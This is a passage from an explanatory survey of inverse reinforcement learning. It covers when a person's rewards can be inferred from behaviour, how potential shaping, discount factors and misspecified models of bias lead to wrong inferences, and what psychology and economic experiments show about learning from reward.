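The value of an action includes the later rewards Ana gets if she then chooses well. Chopping was worth −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, and it is now worth 8 + 0.9 × (−5) = 3.5. Chopping still beats bread by 0.5 when the onion is whole, and soup still beats bread by 2 when it is chopped, so the best policy is unchanged. A Boltzmann-rational Ana with β at 1 also acts with the same probabilities as before, chopping on 62 per cent of evenings and then making soup 88 per cent of the time. But the original Ana dislikes chopping and does it to get soup she likes, while the new Ana loves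 chopping and dislikes the soup.

Allowing rewards to depend on how an action turns out adds another source of ambiguity. Suppose a pot of soup turns out well nine times in ten and burns otherwise. A reward of 10 for good soup and −10 for burnt soup averages 8. So does a reward of 7 for good soup and 17 for burnt soup, which describes someone who prefers it burnt. Both lead to the same choices as long as the chance of burning stays at one in ten. Skalse and Abate prove that, once β is known, Boltzmann-rational behaviour determines the reward except for potential shaping and shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes that leave the average unchanged.

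### Counting what one environment leaves open

Cao and colleagues measure the ambiguity by counting. In a task with n states and k actions, the observer wants nk rewards, one for each action in each state. The policy supplies only k − 1 independent numbers per state, because the probabilities must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state. The observer can choose any value v(s) for each state, and exactly one reward function will then fit both those values and the behaviour:

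r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) / β + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the possible next states)

This formula is for maximum causal entropy IRL. Setting v to zero everywhere gives the raw logarithms again, and every other choice of v gives a potential shaping of them. Cao and colleagues describe the underlying difficulty as separating immediate rewards from future ones. Ana's choice to chop shows how good chopping is in total, which combines the reward for chopping itself with the reward for the soup it leads to.

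### Watching the same person in different environments

An observer can tell the two rewards apart by changing how much the future counts. Suppose that on some evenings Ana is on call for work, and after she chops the onion there is a 44 per cent chance that the phone rings and dinner ends with no further reward. This affects her choice to chop in the same way as lowering γ from 0.9 to about 0.5. Under the original reward, chopping is then worth −1 + 0.5 × 5 = 1.5, so she would chop on only 18 per cent of those evenings. Under the shaped reward, it is worth 8 + 0.5 × (−5) = 5.5, so she would chop on 92 per cent of them. A few weeks of on-call evenings would be enough to show which reward Ana has.

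The observer can also work out the reward directly. Let V be the value of having a chopped onion, and let d be the reward for chopping minus the reward for bread. The log-odds of chopping are 0.5 on ordinary evenings and −1.5 when Ana is on call, so

0.9V + d = 0.5

0.5V + d = −1.5

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.4V = 2, so soup is worth 5 (V = 5) and chopping is 4 worse than bread (d = −4). The choices still don't fix the separate rewards for chopping and bread when the onion is whole, because adding the same amount to both would change no choice on any evening. If the observer assumes that bread tastes the same whatever state the onion is in, the reward for bread is 3 and the reward for chopping is −1.

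Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. An observer can recover a reward function up to a constant from two people who share it, or from one person acting in two settings, provided that the discount factors or the dynamics differ in the right way. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a computable test for whether they do. For each action in each state, the two settings must imply the same reward, which gives one equation. The unknowns are the values of the n states in each setting, 2n in all. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank of this system, meaning the number of independent equations, is 2n − 1. When only the discount factor differs, this requires that the actions lead to sufficiently different states. Ana's kitchen fails the test because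 no action brings back a whole onion.

In simulations by Rolland and colleagues, random environments with 18 states passed in all 100 trials, each with a rank of 35. A grid of 100 squares also passed when a walker's moves went astray more often in one setting than in the other. However, passing is not enough with real data. In Ana's case, the observer divided by 0.4, the difference between the two discount factors. If the factors had been 0.9 and 0.88, the same division would have multiplied any error in the estimated log-odds by 50.

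An observer cannot identify some rewards, however many settings they try. Rolland and colleagues prove that the full reward is never identifiable if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including the person's actions. Ana may be much happier on sunny days, but she cannot make the sun shine, so that happiness has no effect on what she does. Similarly, on evenings when nothing she does affects Ben's dinner, an observer cannot tell from her behaviour whether she wants him to eat well.

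Stronger assumptions about the reward can help when behaviour alone doesn't identify it. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a firm deciding how much to invest, in which productivity changes independently of the firm's decisions. Identifying the reward required a matrix of rank 799, but the rank was only 552. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), they recovered the weights exactly.

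An observer can sometimes infer the reward from behaviour in a single environment. Kim and colleagues study tasks with deterministic outcomes and a deadline, where the reward for an action is the same at every step. Under the maximum-entropy model, the observer can infer each path's total reward, up to a constant, from how often the agent takes that path. Each total is a sum of rewards for single actions, so the observer can solve for those rewards if the possible paths are varied enough.

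For example, suppose a mouse must move back and forth between two chambers, choosing one of two tunnels each time. Over ten steps it makes five moves from each chamber, whichever tunnels it picks. Adding 1 to the reward for every move out of the first chamber and subtracting 1 from every move out of the second would therefore leave all the totals unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that, when the mouse can get from any action to any other, the way to avoid this problem is to ensure that no number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop. Letting the mouse stay still achieves this, because it creates a loop of length one, but the deadline must also be far enough away for the mouse to use the extra paths.

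### When the ambiguity matters

A machine that will cook for Ana in the same kitchen, with the same discount factor, does not need to identify the right reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule that ambiguity is harmless when every compatible reward leads to the same outcome. Skalse and Abate show that if Ana is Boltzmann-rational, all the compatible rewards rank every possible policy in the same order. The guarantee is weaker if we assume that she always chooses optimally, because the compatible rewards can then have the same best policies but rank the others differently. A machine that could not carry out a best policy might therefore pick a poor substitute.

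The two rewards can lead to different actions when the machine can do something new. Suppose it can hand Ana a chopped onion at the start of the evening. This raises the value of her evening from 3.5 to 5 under the original reward, so the machine should do it. But it lowers the value from 3.5 to −5 under the shaped reward, so a machine using that reward would withhold the onion.

Skalse and Abate prove that if the transition probabilities or the discount factor change at all, some compatible rewards may give completely wrong advice, except in trivial tasks where actions make no difference. This happens because the potential can be arbitrarily large. If the chopped onion has a potential of −1,000 and γ falls from 0.9 to 0.89, the true value of chopping falls only to 3.45, still better than bread at 3, but its value under the shaped reward is −6.55. This is a worst-case result, and a prior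 that makes enormous rewards unlikely would exclude many of the worst candidates, but the observer would then be relying on the prior as well as on Ana's behaviour.

Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition for safe transfer to a new environment. Every compatible reward will work there if watching the person in that environment would not have narrowed the set of compatible rewards. This condition can hold even when the reward is not identifiable. In one test, a walker crossed a grid while the wind pushed it about. No number of demonstrations could identify the full reward, since the walker did not control the wind. But after demonstrations under four different wind patterns, the inferred reward produced the best policy under new patterns.

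Rescaling rewards is harmless for one person but becomes a serious problem when a machine adds up the rewards of several people. Suppose Ana picks soup over stew 88 per cent of the time and Ben picks stew over soup 73 per cent of the time. If β is 1 for both, Ana's rewards for the two dishes differ by 2 and Ben's by 1, so a machine that maximises the sum will make soup. If Ben is simply more careless, with a β of one third, his rewards differ by 3 and the machine should make stew. We cannot tell from these choices whether Ben cares less than Ana or makes more mistakes. Amin and Singh put rewards in a standard form by setting the worst state to 0 and the best to 1. This convention is reasonable for describing one person, but using it to add up rewards across people assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake.

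The weight on others, λ, also depends on the units of reward. When passing an onion lowered Ana's reward by 2 and raised Ben's by 5, her choice to pass it implied that λ was greater than 0.4. If the observer doubles all of Ben's rewards, his gain becomes 10 and the same choice implies only that λ is greater than 0.2. Saying that Ana gives Ben 40 per cent of the weight she gives herself therefore means little until their rewards are on a common scale.

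### Choosing the environments

An observer who can change the environment can create situations that reveal more about the reward instead of waiting for them to occur. Amin and Singh proposed choosing environments as a scientist chooses experiments. They proved that an observer free to set any transition probabilities needs only a small number of experiments to recover the reward, apart from its scale and an added constant. Few observers have that freedom, so later researchers have studied how to choose well from a fixed list of environments.

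Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider cases where the environment is easy to change but demonstrations are hard to get. In a driving simulator, for example, resetting the road conditions takes moments, but each demonstration takes a skilled driver's time. Their method first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment where the demonstrator's behaviour would depend most on the aspects of the reward that are still uncertain, requests a demonstration there and updates the estimate.

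They prove that after the first phase the error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of listed environments. An environment outside the list may have an additional error that more demonstrations cannot remove, because it comes from parts of the reward that do not affect behaviour in any of the listed environments.

The benefit of choosing environments carefully depends on which ones are available. Villin and colleagues collected 100 demonstrations from sets of ten simulated environments, then tested the inferred rewards in 1,000 new ones. When the ten differed from one another to about the same degree, actively choosing the next environment was only slightly better than cycling through them. When some were near-duplicates and others were unusual, active choice reduced the worst loss from 0.196 to 0.126. Learning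 from one fixed environment gave a loss of 0.244. In a set of 100 random mazes, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling did with 100.

The method often picked mazes in which every goal was walled off. The simulated demonstrator then wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the squares it could reach.

Those results came from a version that skipped the first phase, on which the mathematical guarantee depends. In the mazes, the full method performed worse at first and matched this version after about 60 demonstrations. All the demonstrators were simulated, and they made mistakes in exactly the way the method assumed, with a known β. Researchers also can't redesign a person's life as freely as a maze. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one person as their circumstances change, which works if the person adapts to each change while their reward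 stays the same. Another possibility is to compare groups of people who live under different conditions, if their rewards have enough in common.

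## The assumption that people choose nearly optimally

An observer who watches Ana in many different kitchens can identify her reward only with the right model of how she chooses. People forget things, put off tasks they care about and act on false information. A model that leaves this out can lead the observer to infer a reward far from what the person wants.

### Three standard models

Most IRL methods rely on one of three behavioural models, which Skalse and Abate define in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Let Q*(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and choosing perfectly from then on.

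- An **optimal** person always takes an action with the highest Q*.
- A **Boltzmann-rational** person follows the exp(β × value) rule, with Q* as the value.
- A **causal-entropy-maximising** person follows the policy with the highest average total of γᵗ × (reward + α × H), summed over all steps t. H is the entropy of their choice at each step, and α sets how much that entropy is worth.

For a single choice, the last two models make the same predictions if β = 1/α. Their predictions can differ for longer tasks, because a person who maximises causal entropy prefers situations with many options. Suppose the pantry holds one meal with a reward of 1, and the freezer holds ten meals with a reward of 0.5 each. With α and β at 1 and no discounting, a Boltzmann-rational Ana compares the best meal in each place and goes to the pantry on 62 per cent of evenings. If she maximises causal entropy instead,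 the freezer has a value of 0.5 + ln 10 = 2.8 to her, and she goes there on 86 per cent of evenings. An observer who wrongly assumed that she was Boltzmann-rational would then conclude that a frozen meal's reward is 1.8 higher than the pantry meal's, when it is actually 0.5 lower.

Real people make the same mistake again and again, but none of the three models describes this behaviour. Skalse and Abate cite work by Orsini and colleagues that found observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard models.

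### A paper left until the last day

In an essay on the Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans show how a repeated mistake can mislead an observer. In their example, Alice has nine days to write a paper. Each day she can work, which finishes the paper and gives her a reward of −1, or relax, which gives her a reward of 0. If she works, she later receives R, the value she places on a finished paper, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. The observer knows everything except R. Alice relaxes for eight days and writes the paper on the ninth.

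A perfectly rational person would write the paper on the first day or never, since waiting saves no effort and adds to the penalty. Steinhardt and Evans ran Bayesian IRL on Alice's choices with two behavioural models. The first assumes she chooses optimally apart from random errors, and estimates how common those errors are. The second also allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight given to an outcome, good or bad, falls steeply over the first few days of delay and more gently after that. After Alice has relaxed for six days, the first model gives a very high probability that R is less than 1, meaning that she does not care enough about the paper to do the work. The second model never gives this a high probability.

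The first model goes wrong because it treats each day's error as independent. Someone who cares about the paper but relaxes by mistake on three days in ten has less than a one in a thousand chance of relaxing six days in a row, while someone who does not care and relaxes on nine days in ten has about an even chance. Each further day of delay strengthens the wrong conclusion that Alice does not care. When she finally writes the paper, the model fits the whole record with a high rate of random error, and its estimate of R returns roughly to where it stood before the first day, even though finishing the paper ought to be good evidence that she cares about it.

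Alice can care about the paper and still delay. Suppose she divides every reward and cost by one plus its delay in days, R is 2.5, and it arrives the day after she works. Ignoring the tiny penalty, working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her, while working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33, so she waits. She makes the same comparison each day and keeps waiting until the ninth day, when she can no longer put it off. She then works, because 0.25 is better than nothing. Ordinary discounting cannot produce this pattern, because it multiplies the value of the whole plan by γ for each day of delay, so a plan worth carrying out tomorrow is worth even more today.

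### Unavailable options, false beliefs and long plans

The observer can also be wrong about what a person was able to do. If Ana's cooker is broken and the observer doesn't know it, her suppers of bread may seem to show that she dislikes soup. It is also difficult to decide what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. A program that labels the blow as an ordinary action treats the reflex as evidence about the pilot's values.

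False beliefs cause similar trouble. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, and the observer assumes they knew it was closed, the best explanation is that they wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. Forgetting can also mislead the observer, since a person who keeps forgetting a password and resetting it may appear to enjoy resetting passwords.

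When people follow long plans, IRL can infer the wrong goal even if its model of how they plan is nearly right. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of their actions correctly. A model with the right goal could score 100 per cent, but a few small errors about how the person plans could bring it below 99. A method that selects for predictive accuracy would then choose the wrong goal. The available records often make this error more likely by leaving out the goal. For example, a website may log a student reading course notes every day but not the exam or the job that followed.

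Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to expect the right model to predict the details of behaviour better, because people who study for an exam behave differently from people who study for fun, but they say this isn't guaranteed. In language modelling, programs that treated text as a chain of words predicted it better than programs built on grammatical structure, although linguists had good reasons to expect the opposite.

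### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer cannot infer both Alice's rewards and her tendency to procrastinate from her behaviour alone.

A planner is whatever turns a person's rewards into actions. Formally, it is a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy, p(R). The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The observer knows the policy and must split it into a planner and a reward function. Any pair for which p(R) equals the observed policy fits perfectly.

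Every possible reward function belongs to such a pair. To see this, take a planner that ignores its input and always returns Ana's actual policy. It fits her behaviour whether the reward favours soup, bread or burning down the kitchen. Several other pairs also fit an Ana who regularly makes soup:

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: chooses the best plan | R | She likes soup and makes it on purpose |
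| Anti-rational: chooses the worst plan | −R | She hates soup and keeps making it by mistake |
| Fixed: does the same thing whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing |
| Greedy: maximises the immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| Anti-greedy: minimises the immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Everything she does is a mistake |

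The reversal in the second row works for any planner p, including a realistic one with many biases. The reversed planner, −p, acts on any reward as p would act on the negative of that reward. Pairing −p with −R therefore produces the same actions as pairing p with R, because the two minus signs cancel. If R includes concern for Ben, the reversed pair describes an Ana who wants to harm Ben but keeps helping him by mistake.

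More observation does not help, because the observer in this argument already knows what Ana would do in every situation and would learn nothing new from the experiments that expose potential shaping. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy a machine adopts, its loss would be at least half of the largest possible loss under some reward that fits Ana's behaviour. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without some further assumption.

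### Why preferring simpler explanations does not help

Many theories fit any set of scientific data, and scientists usually prefer the simpler ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this rule could identify the right planner and reward. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

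Suppose the shortest program for Ana's policy has 10,000 bits. In any pair that fits her behaviour, one short instruction to apply the planner to the reward produces this policy, so no such pair can be much shorter than 10,000 bits. The fixed planner with zero reward adds only a few instructions to the policy, so it might take 10,050 bits. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs are almost as short, because their rewards just compare each action with the policy, so all three pairs are close to the minimum length.

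A pair that people would accept as reasonable probably needs more information, because it has to specify which of Ana's actions are mistakes and how serious each one is, and the policy does not contain this. Suppose the extra information adds 500 bits. Under a simplicity prior that halves the probability for each extra bit, the reasonable pair would start out 2⁴⁵⁰ times less probable than the fixed planner.

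Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the reasonable pair is so complex, but they give evidence for it. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect appears stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include such details. People also disagree about what is rational. American and Indian participants in one study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and participants in another changed their minds about a standard decision puzzle after hearing an argument. Any division of behaviour into preferences and mistakes therefore contains information about whoever made it.

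The reversed pair is a more serious problem because it does not depend on the conjecture. Adding a minus sign to both the planner and the reward takes only a few instructions, so the pair with −R is about as simple as the pair with R. A machine that learned −R would work against everything Ana wants, whereas one that learned a zero reward would have no reason to help her, and one that learned the greedy pair would preserve her mistakes.

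The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the right pair, but they would need to know the right pair first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem. Another proposal is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This excludes the fixed, greedy and anti-greedy pairs, but mixtures of them could still pass. The reversed pair could also pass whenever the original does.

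### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions that no amount of observation could supply. These are assumptions about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They think people must already share some of these, since people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. They do not list the assumptions, but hope that a small set would let the observer infer the rest from data.

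They use a poker example to sketch one possible source of such assumptions. A player has a very strong hand, which her opponent, Bob, can beat only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. If an observer could look inside her decision process, finding a calculation based on the cards would suggest the first motive, and finding one based on Bob's manner would suggest the second. But the observer would need to know what the parts of the process mean, which is hard for a computer program and much harder for a brain. It would be easier to watch her play when she already knows Bob's cards, but the observer would then be assuming that she acts sensibly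 on what she knows.

The Boltzmann-rational model is a normative assumption. It rules out the anti-rational planner by making better actions more likely. The argument therefore allows IRL to work if an assumption like this one is close enough to the truth.

### How much error each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate work out how much an observer's model of behaviour can differ from a person's actual behaviour when the observer infers that person's reward. The observer has unlimited data but assumes one behavioural model while the person follows another. The error is tolerable if the inferred reward is always equivalent to the true one. The weaker standard of equivalence requires both rewards to have the same best policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

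| Observer's model | Errors that leave the best policies correct | Errors that leave the whole ranking correct |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None; the ranking may be wrong even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if every action has some chance and the best actions are the most likely | A wrong β |
| Causal-entropy-maximising | A wrong α, and others with no simple description | A wrong α |

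The Boltzmann-rational model is the most tolerant of mistakes. If someone picks their favourite drink on 60 per cent of mornings, for whatever reason, an observer using the model can still tell which drink that is. But the observer may draw the wrong conclusion about Alice, because her most common choice, relaxing, is the wrong one on each of the first eight days.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose Ana values soup at 10 but is impatient, with a γ of 0.5, so she eats bread. An observer who assumes γ is 0.9 will conclude that soup is worth less than 7.8 to her. With the correct γ, her choice shows only that it is worth less than 38. The observer has mistaken her impatience for liking soup less. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, find this sensitivity somewhat surprising, because researchers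 often choose the discount factor rather arbitrarily.

The three models are equally sensitive to wrong transition probabilities. Suppose a walker is on slippery ground, where a step to the right goes straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. The average reward for the step is 1 if every outcome gives 1, and also if going straight right gives −1 and each diagonal gives 2. If the other directions follow the same pattern, both rewards lead to the same behaviour, so an observer who thinks the ground is firm must infer the same reward in both cases. But on firm ground one reward favours going right and the other favours going left, so the inferred reward must be badly wrong in at least one case.

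Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that a small error in γ or in the transition probabilities can do great harm to the inferred reward, though in 2022 they had presumed that it would do little. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders, and 0.5 means that they are roughly unrelated. However small the error, no standard model can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one, except in trivial tasks where actions make no difference.

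They also prove that tiny errors in the observed policy can lead to a reward with nearly the opposite ranking. Someone who picks tea on 50.1 per cent of mornings slightly prefers tea, while someone who picks it on 49.9 per cent slightly prefers coffee, and it would take hundreds of thousands of mornings to tell them apart. Skalse and Abate admit that this example is not very worrying. The distance ignores how strong a preference is, so reversing a faint one counts as a complete error even though it would make almost no difference to the drinker. But excluding rewards close to zero does not avoid the theorem, because a reward can be large because of something the person receives whatever they do.

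These are again worst-case results, and background knowledge can exclude the worst cases. For example, if only one transition in the whole task carries a reward, a wrong discount factor no longer changes which policies are best. Experiments are more encouraging than the theorems. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues tested IRL with many models of bias from psychology and found that a wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrank as the model improved.

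### Modelling the biases or learning them

One response is to use better behavioural models, but someone has to think of each bias in advance. Evans and colleagues have built hyperbolic discounting into IRL, and Singh and colleagues have done the same for attitudes to risk. The model that did well on Alice's paper would not account for a forgotten password.

The alternative is to learn the biases from data. An observer who knows from another source what a person wants in one task can learn how they plan there, and then assume they plan the same way in other tasks. The observer then doesn't have to infer the planner and the reward from the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate describe an experimental study in which Shah and colleagues learned the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps and found significant practical difficulties.

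Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, model people as looking only a short way ahead, with the distance depending on the situation. They used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated motorway. Their method learns one reward and trains several policies on it. Each policy adds up rewards over a different number of steps and estimates the rewards after that. The number of steps is 2, 3, 5 or 10 for the pedestrians, and the equivalent of 2.4 to 4.8 seconds for the drivers. A separate network estimates how much weight each policy should get in each situation.

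On road layouts and traffic scenarios kept out of training, they counted how often the model's most probable action was the one the participant took:

| Method | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL with unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture of depths that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
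| Direct imitation, with no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Assuming that people have limited foresight clearly improves the predictions, and letting that foresight vary improves them further. But direct imitation still predicts actions better, and on the motorway a simple rule based on the time left before a collision did as well as imitation.

The experiment provides less evidence about what the participants wanted. The new method's rewards correlated with those of standard IRL at about 0.75 on average for the pedestrians and 0.86 for the drivers. Repeated runs of the same method agreed only slightly better or about as well, so most of the gain seems to come from the planner. The training procedure also limits how much varying foresight can affect the learned reward, because it gives every depth equal weight while learning the reward and estimates the weights for each situation only afterwards.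 Nobody knows the participants' true rewards, so the experiment cannot show whether the inferred ones are more accurate.

Kim and colleagues also compared their estimates of foresight with questionnaire answers. Pedestrians whose estimated foresight varied more between situations reported less anxiety (correlation −0.30), but the correlation weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for task scores. Drivers who reported more impulsive behaviour changed their foresight more when another car was near (adjusted correlation 0.42). But that measure of foresight was only weakly reproducible between training runs, so the result needs repeating.

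Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume only that each person's behaviour falls short of the best by no more than a stated amount, ε, so they don't need to describe people's biases. They keep the rewards under which this is true for everyone, so adding people can narrow the set but never widen it. A reward that is the same everywhere always meets this condition, so they pick the reward in the set that most clearly separates the people's behaviour from a baseline known to be worse.

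They prove that this can recover a suitable reward even if nobody in the group is close to optimal, as long as the group's behaviour covers enough of the task. They tested this on a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals that work as short cuts. Each simulated person knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal under the inferred reward, where zero is ideal. As the number of people rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall under their method fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum-entropy IRL it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, including their shared mistakes.

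A second test used a small language model and arithmetic problems that required five tools. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use one tool correctly and made errors with the others. The reward learned by the new method scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32 per cent for maximum-entropy IRL and 50 per cent for random guessing.

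Limiting the total loss, rather than the loss from each action, suits a case like Alice's. Suppose the penalty for lateness is 0.01 a day. If Alice values the paper at 2.5, finishing it on the ninth day leaves her only 0.08 worse off than finishing on the first. If she values it at 0.5, writing it leaves her 0.58 worse off than never working. An ε of 0.1 would keep the first explanation and exclude the second, without any theory of procrastination.

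The value of ε is still a normative assumption, because it limits how irrational a person is assumed to be. Kim and colleagues suggest that users who do not know the value start with a high one and lower it while checking the results. This is workable for arithmetic, where anyone can verify the answer, but much harder for Ana's dinners, because checking how far she falls short of her best would require knowing what she wants. If ε were set too low, it would exclude her true reward.

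## The assumption that people learn by reinforcement

Despite their name, most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods don't assume that the person being observed is learning. They treat Ana as if she had already solved a reinforcement learning problem and were acting on the solution, with some mistakes. A stronger claim is that learning from reward produces her actions, so that she passes Ben an onion because passing onions has led to reward before.

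Whether people choose nearly optimally is a separate question from whether they learn by reinforcement. Someone who follows her grandmother's recipes may cook optimally without having learned anything from reward, while a beginner who learns entirely from reward may choose badly for weeks. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) call the name IRL "somewhat of a misnomer", because assuming that people choose nearly optimally leads to very different inferences from assuming that they are learning.

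Researchers who fit learning models to people's choices may not intend the models to describe the brain. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* uses such a model "with no claim that it maps onto specific underlying neural mechanisms", and says the model is expected to capture some effects of working memory as well.

### Evidence that people learn from reward

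The simplest learning rule keeps one number for each action, its expected reward V, and corrects that number after every try:

new V = V + α × (R − V)

R is the reward received, and α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. The difference R − V is the reward prediction error. If passing an onion brings Ana a reward of 3, her V starts at zero and α is 0.2, V rises to 0.6 after the first pass, 1.08 after the second and 1.46 after the third. The steps get smaller because the reward is less of a surprise each time. Researchers still use this rule as a standard of comparison. For example, *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance* fits it to monkeys' behaviour and compares the resulting prediction errors with the dopamine in their brains.

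Psychologists had reason to believe that surprise drives learning before anyone found a matching signal in the brain. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes Leon Kamin's discovery of blocking. If a rat already knows that a light predicts food, pairing a tone with the light and the food teaches it almost nothing about the tone, because the light has already made the food unsurprising.

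In 1997, Schultz, Dayan and Montague showed that many dopamine neurons in macaques behaved much as the theory predicted. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the recorded neurons fired more after an unexpected reward, less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and at their usual rate when a fully expected reward came. Later experiments tested whether the signal causes learning. Steinberg and colleagues found that stimulating dopamine neurons in rats was enough to overcome blocking, so the rats learned about a cue they would otherwise have ignored. Other researchers found that inhibiting the neurons produced the effects of a disappointing outcome.

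Erev and Roth found in 1998 and 2007 that simple learning rules also predict remarkably well how people play a variety of economic games. This matters for judging altruism because players who are still learning can appear generous.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, studied 616 people, mostly students in Switzerland. Each member of a group of four received 20 units of money per round and could put any number of them into a shared pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each unit given returned 0.4 to the giver and provided 1.2 in total to the other three. An observer who assumed that people choose optimally would conclude that anyone who gave put a weight λ of at least 0.5 on others, because they gave up 0.6 to provide 1.2.

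In games like this one, giving usually declines over repeated rounds. *The stability of conditional cooperation* offers two possible explanations. Self-interested people may slowly learn how the game works, or people with some concern for fairness may react to partners who give little. Burton-Chellew and Guérin separated the two by changing what players saw after each of nine rounds. Giving fell from 49 to 18 per cent of players' money among those who saw only their own earnings, and from 47 to 29 per cent among those who saw only what their groupmates gave. Showing players their earnings as well as their groupmates' gifts made giving fall faster than showing the gifts alone, although players could have calculated the earnings themselves.

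Before the main game, the participants played one round with computers that chose at random. No other person could gain from their gifts, yet 82 per cent gave something, and the average gift was 41 per cent of their money. The observer would have inferred a λ of at least 0.5 for those who gave, although they helped nobody. Other experiments support the same conclusion. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* reports that people learned from their earnings even when all their groupmates were computers that chose at random. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* cites an analysis of 237 public-goods games, which found that people stopped giving sooner when they could more easily learn that giving lost them money.

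These findings are good evidence that learning from earnings changes how much people give, but they do not show that everyone is selfish. When Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked participants about their motives, 54 per cent said that they wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves. Another 28 per cent wanted to avoid unequal outcomes, and 12 per cent wanted to help the group even at their own expense. Some participants may also have given to computers out of a habit of cooperating in everyday life, which the experiment could not distinguish from misunderstanding the rules.

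### Planning, innate responses and habits

People can act well in situations where they have had no rewards to learn from. Someone who has never flooded a kitchen can foresee that a running tap could flood it, and turn the tap off. People also have innate responses, such as recoiling from a bitter taste, which can compete with what they have learned from experience.

Habits cause the opposite problem, because they can outlast the reward that created them. An animal with a well-practised habit of working for food may keep working when it is full. The habit is based on how rewarding the action used to be and holds no information about what the action leads to, so being full doesn't change it. An observer who assumed the animal was choosing sensibly would infer that it still wanted food.

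Even this account of habits may give reward too large a role. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, analysed seven datasets covering 594 people. In most of the experiments, participants learned by trial and error which of three responses went with each of two to six items. With few items, they soon stopped repeating their mistakes. With six items, in most of the datasets, they were about as likely to repeat the wrong answer they had given more often as to give the other one. A reinforcement learner would have learned to avoid the mistake it had made more often.

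Collins found that two processes working together explained the data better. Working memory uses feedback, but it holds little and forgets quickly. A slower habit process strengthens whatever response the person makes, correct or not. The habit process cannot learn the right answers alone, but working memory leads the person to them often enough for habits to form.

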